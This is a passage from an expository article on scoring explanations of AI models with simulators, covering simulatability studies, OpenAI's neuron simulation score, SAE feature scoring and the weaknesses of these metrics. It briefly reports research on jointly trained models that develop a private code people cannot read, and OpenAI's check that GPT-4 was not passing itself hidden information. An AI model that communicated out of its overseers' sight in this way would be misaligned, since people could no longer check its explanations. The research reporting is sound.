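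Chan and colleagues reproduced the contrast with five people by shifting every letter one place in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp"), which made everyday knowledge of little use. The gain from a restated answer was 71.6 points on the scrambled text and 51.6 on normal text, though the gain on normal text varied widely between people. The researchers prefer simulators without prior knowledge because these isolate what the explanation adds, but such simulators do not resemble the people who will read the explanation.

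### Training explanations against a simulator

A program can compute the score for any number of explanations, so developers can also train a model to raise it. Hase and colleagues tried this by training a task model and a simulator together. The simulator learned to predict the task model's output. The task model learned to answer questions and imitate human explanations, and its explanations also earned a reward:

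r = α · p(ŷ | x, ê) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | ê)

Here p is the probability the simulator gives to the task model's actual output. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator predict the output when it also sees the input, and the second penalizes explanations that reveal the output by themselves. α was 0.8 or 0.9, so the first term had most of the weight.

The training helped only a little. One of the two methods was unstable. The other reduced leakage from 85.6 to 75.2 percent in one case, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1.

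A simulator and an explainer that learn together may also develop a private code. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a "speaker" model to describe one of two pictures so that a "listener" model could pick it out. When the speaker was free to invent its messages, the listener picked the right picture 98 percent of the time. People who read the same messages were right 50 percent of the time, which is chance.

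Keeping the messages in good English didn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. At first the listener was right 88 percent of the time and people were right 92 percent of the time. When training could also adjust how both models processed the images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, so people had to guess, but the listener chose correctly. Training had presumably given the message some extra meaning for the two models, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

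One remedy for this drift is to train the listener beforehand and then leave it unchanged. With one type of speaker, this raised people's success from 81 to 86 percent. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that their joint training might increase such drift, and their human check did not include the explanations this training produced.

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model for explanations that helped a language model answer related questions, then tested the new explanations on people. An explanation counted as useful if someone who had first answered a question wrongly got it right after reading it. The training produced 2 percent more useful explanations and 4 percent fewer misleading ones. The readers were trying to find the correct answer rather than predict the model, but the result suggests that human readers benefit only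 modestly from explanations trained this way.

Gains on a model-based measure can be much larger. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied the idea to chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Hase and Potts added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one option. A simulator, a separate language model that did not change during training, read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the hint. A second simulator saw only the answer, as a baseline. If the reasoning misled the first simulator, the model rewrote it to acknowledge the hint's influence and was trained on the new version.

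Before training, the simulator caught 12 percent of the SNLI cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Afterwards it caught 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The baseline simulator hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. In one example the trained model wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", which a person can understand as easily as a simulator can, so a private code is a less likely explanation for the gain.

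The improvement was narrow, however. On more general follow-up questions, training raised accuracy by about 2 points, and on some tasks the gain came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning. Training on hints against an option raised a combined measure of hits and false alarms only from 53 to 57 percent, compared with 34 to 72 percent for hints in favor of an option.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

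Pruthi and colleagues dealt with leakage differently. A student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, with the important words marked in each training text. It then predicts the teacher's outputs on new texts without markings, so an explanation that only encodes the answer doesn't help. To test this on movie reviews, they marked words at the start of a review if the teacher's output was positive and the words just after those if it was negative. After 2,000 examples, one student's accuracy was 88.3 percent with these markings and 92.6 percent with none. The best real explanation method, which marked the words the teacher gave the most weight, raised accuracy to 95.2 percent.

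Different student models ranked the explanation methods in broadly similar ways, but a test with people did not confirm the ranking. Thirty crowdworkers, in three groups of ten, studied 40 reviews with markings and then predicted the teacher's output on 20 reviews without them. They were right 69 percent of the time after seeing markings from the top-ranked method, 68 percent after LIME and 75 percent after random markings. None of the differences was significant, and the groups were too small to refute the models' ranking.

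Scores from trained students can also differ from those of other models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared these students with simulators that follow written instructions and receive no special training. For explanations that put a list of important words into a fixed sentence, the correlation between the two kinds of score was weak or negative.

### SimEvals: screening before a human study

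Chen and colleagues used trained simulators for a narrower purpose, to help researchers choose which explanation methods to test in a human study. Researchers can usually test only a few methods, and often pick the best-known ones. To run a SimEval, short for "simulated evaluation", the researcher first generates examples containing exactly the information a participant would see, each paired with the correct answer to the study's question. The researcher then trains a small neural network, the "agent", on these examples and measures its accuracy on new ones. The researcher trains a separate agent for each explanation method, plus one for the condition without explanations.

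Chen and colleagues tried this on three questions. The first was Hase and Bansal's forward simulation on the income data. The second was whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased, which they presented to people as whether a longer piece of furniture would cost more. The third was whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced some people's real ages. They recruited 80 people for each of the furniture and faulty-data questions, with 20 per condition. Participants practiced on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 without.

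| Question | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the model's output? | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Will the output rise? | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Was the data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
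| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it can display its own workings. For the first two questions, the agent's figures are those after 16 training examples.)

Where one method clearly beat the others for the agent, it also did so for people. The agreement on forward simulation is weaker evidence than the agreement on the furniture and faulty-data comparisons, where people and agents worked on the same kind of items with the same information. In forward simulation, the agent had an explanation of the item it was predicting, while Hase and Bansal's participants had no explanations when they made their predictions. The LIME display also included LIME's own estimate of the output. In a version with only the weights, the agent's accuracy after 16 examples fell to 86.3 percent, below its result with Anchors.

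Even there, the agent's accuracy does not predict human accuracy. With SHAP on the faulty data, the agent reached 100 percent and people reached 67 percent. An agent can also learn from feedback to ignore a misleading cue, and people may not. On the furniture question, people with SHAP scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues therefore say that SimEvals should "inform, not replace" human studies, and that small differences between agents may not hold for people.

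Chen and colleagues' pilot studies with people revealed problems that an agent can miss. Participants struggled once an item had three or more features, so the final furniture items had only two. The pilot instructions, which the agent never had to read, also explained in some detail what a positive importance score meant. Several participants took this to mean that the price would go up if the measurement did, and stopped learning from the feedback, so Chen and colleagues shortened the instructions.

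## How the simulation score for a neuron description is computed

T5 had to learn from a task model's outputs before it could simulate that model, and every SimEval needed a newly trained agent. By 2023, large language models followed written instructions well enough to make this training unnecessary. On May 9, 2023, OpenAI published a method in which GPT-4, then its most capable model, writes a description of a neuron and makes the predictions used to test that description.

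In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call the model that contains the neuron the subject model and the model that writes the description the explainer. OpenAI used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, as the subject and the far larger GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

### Explain, simulate, score

1. **Explain.** OpenAI runs the subject model on 50,000 texts and picks out the 20 on which the neuron's activation is highest. The explainer gets some of these as a list, with one token per line and its activation next to it, and completes a sentence about what the neuron responds to.
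2. **Simulate.** The simulator gets the description and a text that the explainer has not seen, without the activations. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. **Score.** A program computes the correlation between the predicted activations and the true ones.

The activations on the explainer's list are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Negative activations become 0, the highest becomes 10, and the rest are scaled in proportion. If the maximum is 6.2, an activation of 3.1 appears as 5. The simulator's prompt includes a few worked examples with other neurons to show the format, and a reminder that most activations will be 0.

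The simulator doesn't write out its predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and OpenAI's method uses these probabilities directly. The prompt lists all the tokens of the text, each followed by a placeholder where the activation would be. At each placeholder, a program looks up the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and computes the expected value:

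s = Σₖ k · pₖ, for k from 0 to 10

Suppose the simulator gives a probability of 0.6 to 0, 0.3 to 5 and 0.1 to 8. The most likely number is 0, but the expected value is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.3. If the simulator had to output a single number, it would probably output 0, just as it would for a token it was sure had a value of 0. The expected value distinguishes these two cases. It also takes little computation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reran this procedure with an open model and needed only one pass through each text, without generating any output.

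The drawback is that the simulator has to be a model whose token probabilities are accessible. In an early case, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as its simulator because OpenAI's public interface did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4.

### The correlation, worked through

Let aₜ be the true activation at token t and sₜ the simulated one, and let ā and s̄ be their averages over all the tokens in all the scoring texts. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation:

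r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose an invented neuron has the description "words for pets, especially dogs", and the text is "The old terrier chased rabbits home", with each word as one token. The true activations average 1.67, and the simulated activations average 1.5.

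| Token | True | Simulated | True minus average | Simulated minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| old | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| terrier | 8 | 6 | 6.33 | 4.5 | 28.5 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| rabbits | 0 | 3 | −1.67 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| home | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The products add up to 33. The squared differences from the average add up to 51.33 for the true activations and 31.5 for the simulated ones, so

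r = 33 / √(51.33 × 31.5) ≈ 0.82

Almost all of the 33 comes from "terrier". A simulator that predicted 1 for "terrier" and 0 for every other token would score 0.97 despite missing the response to "home". A high score therefore mostly means the description accounts for the neuron's strongest activations.

Doubling every simulated value, to (0, 0, 12, 0, 6, 0), doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so r is still 0.82. Chen gives the general rule that multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change r. This helps because the simulator's 0-to-10 scale has no fixed relation to the neuron's own units, but it also means the score can't be used to detect predictions that are all far too large or too small. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that the ablation score, which puts simulated activations into the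 running model, does need the right scale.

OpenAI computes one correlation over the tokens of all the texts together, rather than averaging a separate correlation for each text. The correlation is undefined for a text in which the neuron is never active, but falsely predicting activity there still lowers the pooled score.

### Random texts and top-activating texts

The score also depends heavily on which texts the simulator gets. Random texts best show how the neuron behaves on ordinary input, but most may not activate it at all. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. Five random 64-token excerpts would together have roughly a 3 percent chance of containing an active token. When every true activation is zero, the formula divides by zero and there is no score.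 *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), which compares GPT-2 with a network designed to have more interpretable neurons, excludes such cases.

OpenAI therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which adds texts on which the neuron is highly active. Later papers that follow the procedure usually use five top-activating and five random excerpts, for a total of 640 tokens.

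The mixed score is usually higher than the score on random texts alone. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability* reports averages of 0.063 on the mix and 0.027 on random texts for a 12-layer GPT-2, and 0.054 and 0.031 for a six-layer version. A one-layer version scored about 0.09 on both. The explainers and simulators were much smaller than GPT-4, so only the comparison between the two kinds of text is of interest.

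One reason for the gap is that the explainer wrote the description from top-activating texts, and similar texts are likely to show the same pattern. Such texts also contain the large activations that dominate a correlation. On random texts, more of the variation comes from weaker activations, which may be responses to something else. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes an image-model neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The description "snow and skiing" would predict its activations well on the top images but miss many of the weaker ones.

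Descriptions that are too broad can also score well on this mix. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs and its description is "animals". The top-activating texts are full of dogs, so the description does well on them. It wrongly predicts activation on cats and horses, but five random excerpts may not contain any. A description that is too narrow, such as "terriers", loses points on every spaniel in the top texts. According to the credits of OpenAI's paper, the researcher Leo Gao noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be overly broad.

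*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) considers random texts alone ultimately preferable and uses the mix only because 640 tokens are too few for that. For image models, where each input needs only one prediction, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) computes the correlation over a full test set of 10,000 inputs.

### The scores of 2023

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons OpenAI described scored 0.8 or more. At 0.8, the predictions, once rescaled, account for 64 percent (0.8²) of the variation in the true activations. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting and that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. In a sample of 400 neurons from the release, Chen found an average score of 0.160 and a median of 0.099.

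Scores were lower in later layers, and they fell sharply as the subject model got larger. OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. The decline with size is a drawback because the method was meant to help people check the largest models for safety problems.

A low score has at least three possible causes. The explainer may have written a poor description, the simulator may have misapplied a good one, or the neuron may do something that no short description captures. OpenAI found some evidence for each:

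- Larger explainers produced better-scoring descriptions, though the improvement was slow, and GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those people wrote. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and then revised its description in light of the neuron's activations on them.
- Larger simulators were better too, but by OpenAI's comparison with human simulators they had not caught up with people.
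- Changing the subject model itself, by training it with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation), also raised scores.

Chen's reruns changed only the simulator and kept the same neurons, descriptions and texts. GPT-4's published predictions had an average score of 0.160. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, averaged 0.197, and the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.125. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama could be due to chance, but Jev's lead over GPT-4 is statistically clear. Jev's developer doesn't disclose its training data, so Jev may have seen OpenAI's published activations. Even so, a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the description, so scores from different simulators are not directly comparable.

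Changing the simulator can reverse a comparison. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability* reports that its conclusions held when it replaced a simulator of 7 billion parameters with one of 70 billion. But in the second layer of the two-layer models, its new network scored higher than GPT-2 with the small simulator (0.080 versus 0.044) and lower with the large one (0.071 versus 0.078).

### Searching for directions that are easier to describe

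OpenAI also tested the possibility that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe. A layer with n neurons produces n activations at each token, a₁ to aₙ, and these can be combined with a set of weights:

d = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

Such a combination is called a direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. OpenAI looked for directions with high scores by repeating two steps:

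1. Starting from random weights, have GPT-4 describe the direction and simulate its activations, exactly as for a neuron.
2. Keep the simulated activations fixed and adjust the weights so that the direction's true activations correlate better with them. Then go back to step 1 with the new weights.

The second step holds the simulated values fixed. The correlation then varies smoothly with the weights, so a program can use ordinary calculus to find which small changes to the weights will increase it.

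In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718 is higher than about 98.5 percent of individual neurons' scores.

This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's limitations don't fully explain the low scores, since the same explainer and simulator did well with a different choice of unit. But the comparison is biased in favor of the directions, because the search adjusts a direction to fit the simulator's predictions, whereas a neuron is fixed and the description has to fit it. A high score also doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses the direction in any particular way.

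### How the procedure compares with the test on people

OpenAI's procedure corresponds to the last phase of Hase and Bansal's forward test, when people made predictions after studying explanations. As in that test, the inputs are new, and the simulator must make a prediction for each one. The explainer never saw the scoring texts, so it can't include their answers in the description. This prevents the kind of label leakage that concerned Hase and colleagues.

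The simulator has no learning phase. It sees no activations of the neuron it is simulating, and the worked examples in its prompt come from other neurons. Hase and Bansal's participants had to generalize from 16 explained cases and remember their conclusions, whereas in OpenAI's procedure the explainer does the generalizing and its conclusion stays in the simulator's prompt. The automated test therefore measures how well a ready-made summary can be applied and does not measure how easily someone could learn from the evidence behind it.

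The human test also measured how much explanations improved predictions compared with having no explanation, and the simulation score does not. Using a correlation helps somewhat, because a simulator that always answers "inactive" gets no credit. A simulator could still guess from the text alone, for instance by assuming that an unusual name is more likely than "the" to activate a neuron. To see how much such guessing could contribute, Chen gave Jev descriptions of the wrong neurons, and its average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. Such guessing therefore explains little of this simulator's score, although the way the texts are selected can also reveal part of the answer.

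OpenAI compared its descriptions with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. This comparison can show whether a description captures more than a list of words would. The table consists of measurements of the neuron, so it isn't an explanation-free baseline.

An explanation in the human test usually concerned one output, such as the label of a single movie review. A neuron description is a general claim, so researchers can test it on as many texts as their budget allows. Ten excerpts give 640 predictions, but the result is less stable than one might expect from so many predictions, since a few strong activations can largely determine the correlation. Chen compared rival descriptions of 49 SAE features, using Jev as the simulator and two sets of texts. When Chen split each set in half, the best description differed between the halves for 25 percent of the features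 in one set and 31 percent in the other.

OpenAI also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, partly to rule out that GPT-4 was passing itself information in a form people couldn't read.

### From neurons to SAE features

Four months after OpenAI's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features* applied the procedure to SAE features. The procedure needed no changes because an SAE feature, like a neuron, has one activation per token. GPT-4 wrote each description from five of the 20 top-activating fragments. GPT-3.5, whose token probabilities were available, then simulated the feature on five other top-activating fragments and five random ones.

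Features are active much more rarely than most neurons, however, and this makes the length of the texts important. Anthropic's researchers used a variant with excerpts of only eight tokens. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability* reconstructed it as follows:

| | OpenAI, top-and-random | Anthropic's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of excerpt | 64 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Excerpts for the explainer | 5 top | 15 top, 5 random, 22 across the activation range |
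| Excerpts for the simulator | 5 top, 5 random | 10 top, 5 random, 22 across the activation range, 10 top cut to 3 tokens |

The 22 excerpts consist of two from each of 11 equal intervals between the lowest and highest activation, so they test whether a description also fits moderate activations. The three-token excerpts remove most of the context.

The two versions led to different conclusions about whether SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. With OpenAI's long excerpts, features from small GPT-2 models scored about the same as the models' neurons. With the short excerpts, the features scored higher. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability* attributes this to the features being inactive nearly 99 percent of the time. The simulator has to find the one or two active tokens among 64 in a long excerpt, but among only eight in a short one. Any claim that features are more interpretable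 than neurons therefore needs to include the test settings.

The simulation score is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses it for neurons and, much as OpenAI did, defines it as the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out texts. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that process both images and text. For neurons that respond to both, it averages two correlations, one over the image tokens and one over the text tokens.

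Other versions have dropped parts of the original method. *sae auto interp*, a software package for describing SAE features, offers simulation scoring without the token probabilities, so it loses the fine gradations of the expected value. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has Google's Gemini Flash write its predictions as numbers from 0 to 10. The paper describes these as per-token predictions, but in its published prompt the model is asked how strongly the feature would activate on each text. A simulator that followed this prompt literally would need to recognize which texts activate the feature, but not where in each text the activation occurs.

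Cost has also limited the score's use. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or roughly 13 cents per feature. That is far less than the $50 per method and task that Colin and colleagues paid for tests with people, but SAEs can have tens of millions of features. EleutherAI's own pipeline, which uses simpler yes-or-no questions, would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1.

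Scores that take less compute than simulation often go by the same name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features*, the "autointerpretability score" is a correlation. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an "auto-interpretability score" of 79.5 percent for the features of one layer. This score is the share of texts for which a model correctly predicted whether the feature would be active, so it is a much less impressive result than a correlation of 0.795 would be.

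## Yes-or-no scoring, and which texts are used

Simulation scoring requires a language model to predict a number for every token, and for an SAE feature nearly all of those numbers are zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that this is a lot of work for little information. A simulator could capture most of the variation by predicting the feature's average active value wherever it expected activity and zero everywhere else. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate the texts that activate a feature from those that don't.

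Yes-or-no questions are also much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

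Researchers without access to a model's token probabilities would have had to pay for the last row.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the simulator (usually called the scorer in yes-or-no tests) is given a description and a handful of short texts, and judges whether each text activates the feature. One sample description in Paulo and colleagues' prompt is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is yes for a snippet about the "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about a "defensive end". The scorer doesn't have to identify which token the feature responds to.

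In fuzzing, named after a software-testing technique, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether all the marked tokens fit the description. In correct items, the marks are on tokens where the feature is active. For incorrect items, a program marks roughly as many tokens where the feature is inactive. In the football example, a text is correct if "tight end" is marked and incorrect if "about" and "men" are marked.

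The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of active texts that get a yes + share of inactive texts that get a no)

For fuzzing, correctly and incorrectly marked texts take the place of active and inactive ones. Balanced accuracy matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI, which developed both tests, at first used 50 active and 20 inactive texts per feature for detection. A scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5. Some studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen active text a higher confidence than a randomly chosen inactive one. Chance is again 0.5.

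Paulo and colleagues later used 100 active and 100 inactive texts, with ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones, unlike in a correlation. The median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. To check that the scorer's answers depended on the description, the researchers gave it random descriptions as a control. The median fell to 0.51 on both tests.

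Fuzzing and detection can give the same description very different scores. One feature's description was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and the feature responded to "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". With "is" marked, the scorer could match it to the description, and the fuzzing score was 0.9. The detection score was only 0.43, because many inactive texts also contain a verb of that kind. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing can still be much easier than simulation. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because only the simulator had to predict which part of the address the feature responded to.

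The texts given to the explainer also affect these scores. One feature responded most strongly to "buffer", but also to "buff" and the name "Buffy". Given only the top-activating texts, the explainer produced a description that mentioned only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection. Given texts from across the whole activation range, it produced one that included the other words and scored 0.93. For another feature, the top-activating texts worked better. They led to a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

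Detection is still used, sometimes with very few texts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies features that respond to whole passages of 128 tokens, gives the scorer four active and four inactive passages and has it pick the ones that fit the explanation. With four active passages, the share that the scorer recognizes can change only in steps of 25 percentage points.

### A description that is too broad

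EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its description is just "the word stop", and the scorer applies it perfectly. There are 50 active texts and 50 inactive ones, and none of the inactive texts contains the word. The scorer is right every time:

BA = ½ (50/50 + 50/50) = 1.0

Now swap 25 of the inactive texts for ones with "stop" in some other setting, such as "the bus stop". The scorer says yes to all 25 and gets them wrong:

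BA = ½ (50/50 + 25/50) = 0.75

The description "stop after don't" is too narrow for the same feature. Suppose that "don't" appears in 30 of the 50 active texts and "won't" in the other 20. The same scorer then gives this description ½ (30/50 + 50/50) = 0.8 on both sets. The broad description therefore scores higher than the narrow one on the easy texts but lower on the harder texts.

Random inactive texts are usually the easy kind. Suppose one text in 10,000 activates the feature, and another nine contain "stop" without activating it. A random sample of 50 inactive texts then has about a 96 percent chance of containing no "stop", so the broad description would usually score a perfect 1.0. On ordinary text, though, nine out of ten of its positive predictions would be wrong. Fuzzing would probably not reveal the problem either, because randomly placed marks would rarely land on an inactive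 "stop".

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data, and that random inactive texts are too varied to show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context.

### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether the metrics penalize descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. For each unit, they started with correct labels marking which inputs contain the concept the unit responds to. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding false ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests.

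They ran the tests on 18 metrics, with real units from vision and language models and with idealized ones. To pass, a metric had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units in every test. These are some of the results for real units:

| Metric | Share of units where the score fell: missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
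| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |

Recall is the share of active inputs that the description picks out. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the picked-out inputs that are active: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Three other metrics also passed, but balanced accuracy, AUROC and the top-and-random correlation did not.

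The failures come mostly from rare units. Suppose a unit is active on a fraction p of the inputs and the labels match it perfectly. The extra-labels test adds false labels to another fraction p of the inputs, all of them inactive. The share of inactive inputs with a false label is then p / (1 − p), and balanced accuracy falls by half of that:

drop in BA = ½ · p / (1 − p)

For a unit active on one input in 10,000, balanced accuracy drops by only 0.00005, while precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. The drop in balanced accuracy is below the 0.001 threshold for any unit active on less than about 0.2 percent of inputs, and SAE features are often much rarer than that.

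Changing the metric alone wouldn't fix the "stop" example. On the first set of 100 texts, the broad description has perfect precision and recall, so its F1-score is also 1. F1 reveals the problem only if the inactive set includes enough texts that the description wrongly marks as active. One way to ensure this is to keep active and inactive texts in their natural proportions, but then a feature active on one text in 10,000 requires 10,000 texts for each active one.

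Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable metric must pass their tests, but that passing doesn't guarantee reliability. They also measured how well each metric separated correct from incorrect descriptions of units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, correlation on the full data scored highest, at 0.88. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80 and the top-and-random correlation 0.66. The sampling that OpenAI adopted to save money therefore seems to have made its metric much less able to detect wrong descriptions.

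### Choosing harder texts

Researchers can make the test harder by picking inactive texts that resemble the active ones. In 2024, EleutherAI tried this with texts that activate a feature with a similar SAE direction but not the feature being tested. Such texts are likely to resemble those that activate the tested feature.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses both random and harder inactive texts. For each feature, a scorer judged up to 50 active texts, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 harder inactive texts, on which a similar feature was active. For 100 randomly chosen features of GPT-2, the average AUROC was 0.753 with the random texts and 0.677 with the harder ones. The average was lower with the harder texts in all eight models tested, and it was still lower when the model that wrote the descriptions and the model that scored them swapped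 roles.

The harder texts also reversed the order of Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Gemma's features scored 0.833 with random texts, eight points above GPT-2's, but 0.675 with the harder texts, slightly below GPT-2's. The harder texts may not be equally hard for both models, because features of different models have different neighbors, but the eight-point lead depended on the choice of texts.

However, a similar direction doesn't guarantee a near miss. Among the features with the greatest effect on Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, one scorer's AUROC was higher on the supposedly harder texts than on the random ones (0.625 versus 0.586).

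A language model can also write counterexamples, though EleutherAI doubted in 2024 that models were good at producing text that almost contains a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses model-written counterexamples to challenge claims that certain features respond to reasoning. A language model writes text that fits the suspected pattern but contains no reasoning, and also rewrites real reasoning in different words. Both kinds of text are run through the model under study to check whether they work as counterexamples. Text without reasoning counts against the claim if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and rewritten reasoning counts against it if the activation stays below a twentieth of that maximum. The test can therefore show that a description is too narrow or too broad.

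### Finding the intruder without a description

A low detection score may mean that the feature follows no pattern or that the explainer failed to put the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these two possibilities by leaving out the description. They adapted a test for topic models, which are programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes.

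The original test comes from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009). They added an intruder to a topic's five most probable words and asked people to find the word that didn't belong. Most people pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people can only guess, which suggests that the topic has no clear theme. The intruder had to be improbable in the topic being tested but probable in some other topic, so that people couldn't reject it just for being rare.

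Eight paid online workers did each task, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. At the time, the standard measure of a topic model was how well it predicted the words in new documents. The correlated topic model usually did best on that measure, but the workers had the most trouble finding intruders in its topics.

In Paulo and Belrose's version, called intruder detection, a person or language model sees five texts of 32 tokens each and tries to pick out the intruder. Four of the texts activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Marks show the active tokens in the four texts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time.

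Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and found the intruder 65 percent of the time, or 78 percent when the activations were strongest. Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, so the test still needs a capable model. Paulo and Belrose also designed the task, so other people might do worse at it.

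The intruder test measures whether a feature's texts have something recognizable in common, so it can't replace detection for checking whether a particular description is right. The intruder can also be easy to spot, because it comes from the activity of any other feature, not necessarily a similar one. On the "stop" feature, a reader who never noticed the "don't" and "won't" would still easily find an intruder about a football match. The marks could also unintentionally help the reader, since active tokens often sit next to each other, while random marks are more likely to be scattered.

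### Rules that never read the description

Chen investigated how much such layout details reveal the correct answers in fuzzing. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, stores past fuzzing runs with every text and answer. Chen took 1,001 runs for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small and looked for simple rules that could get the answers right without using the description or the words of the text.

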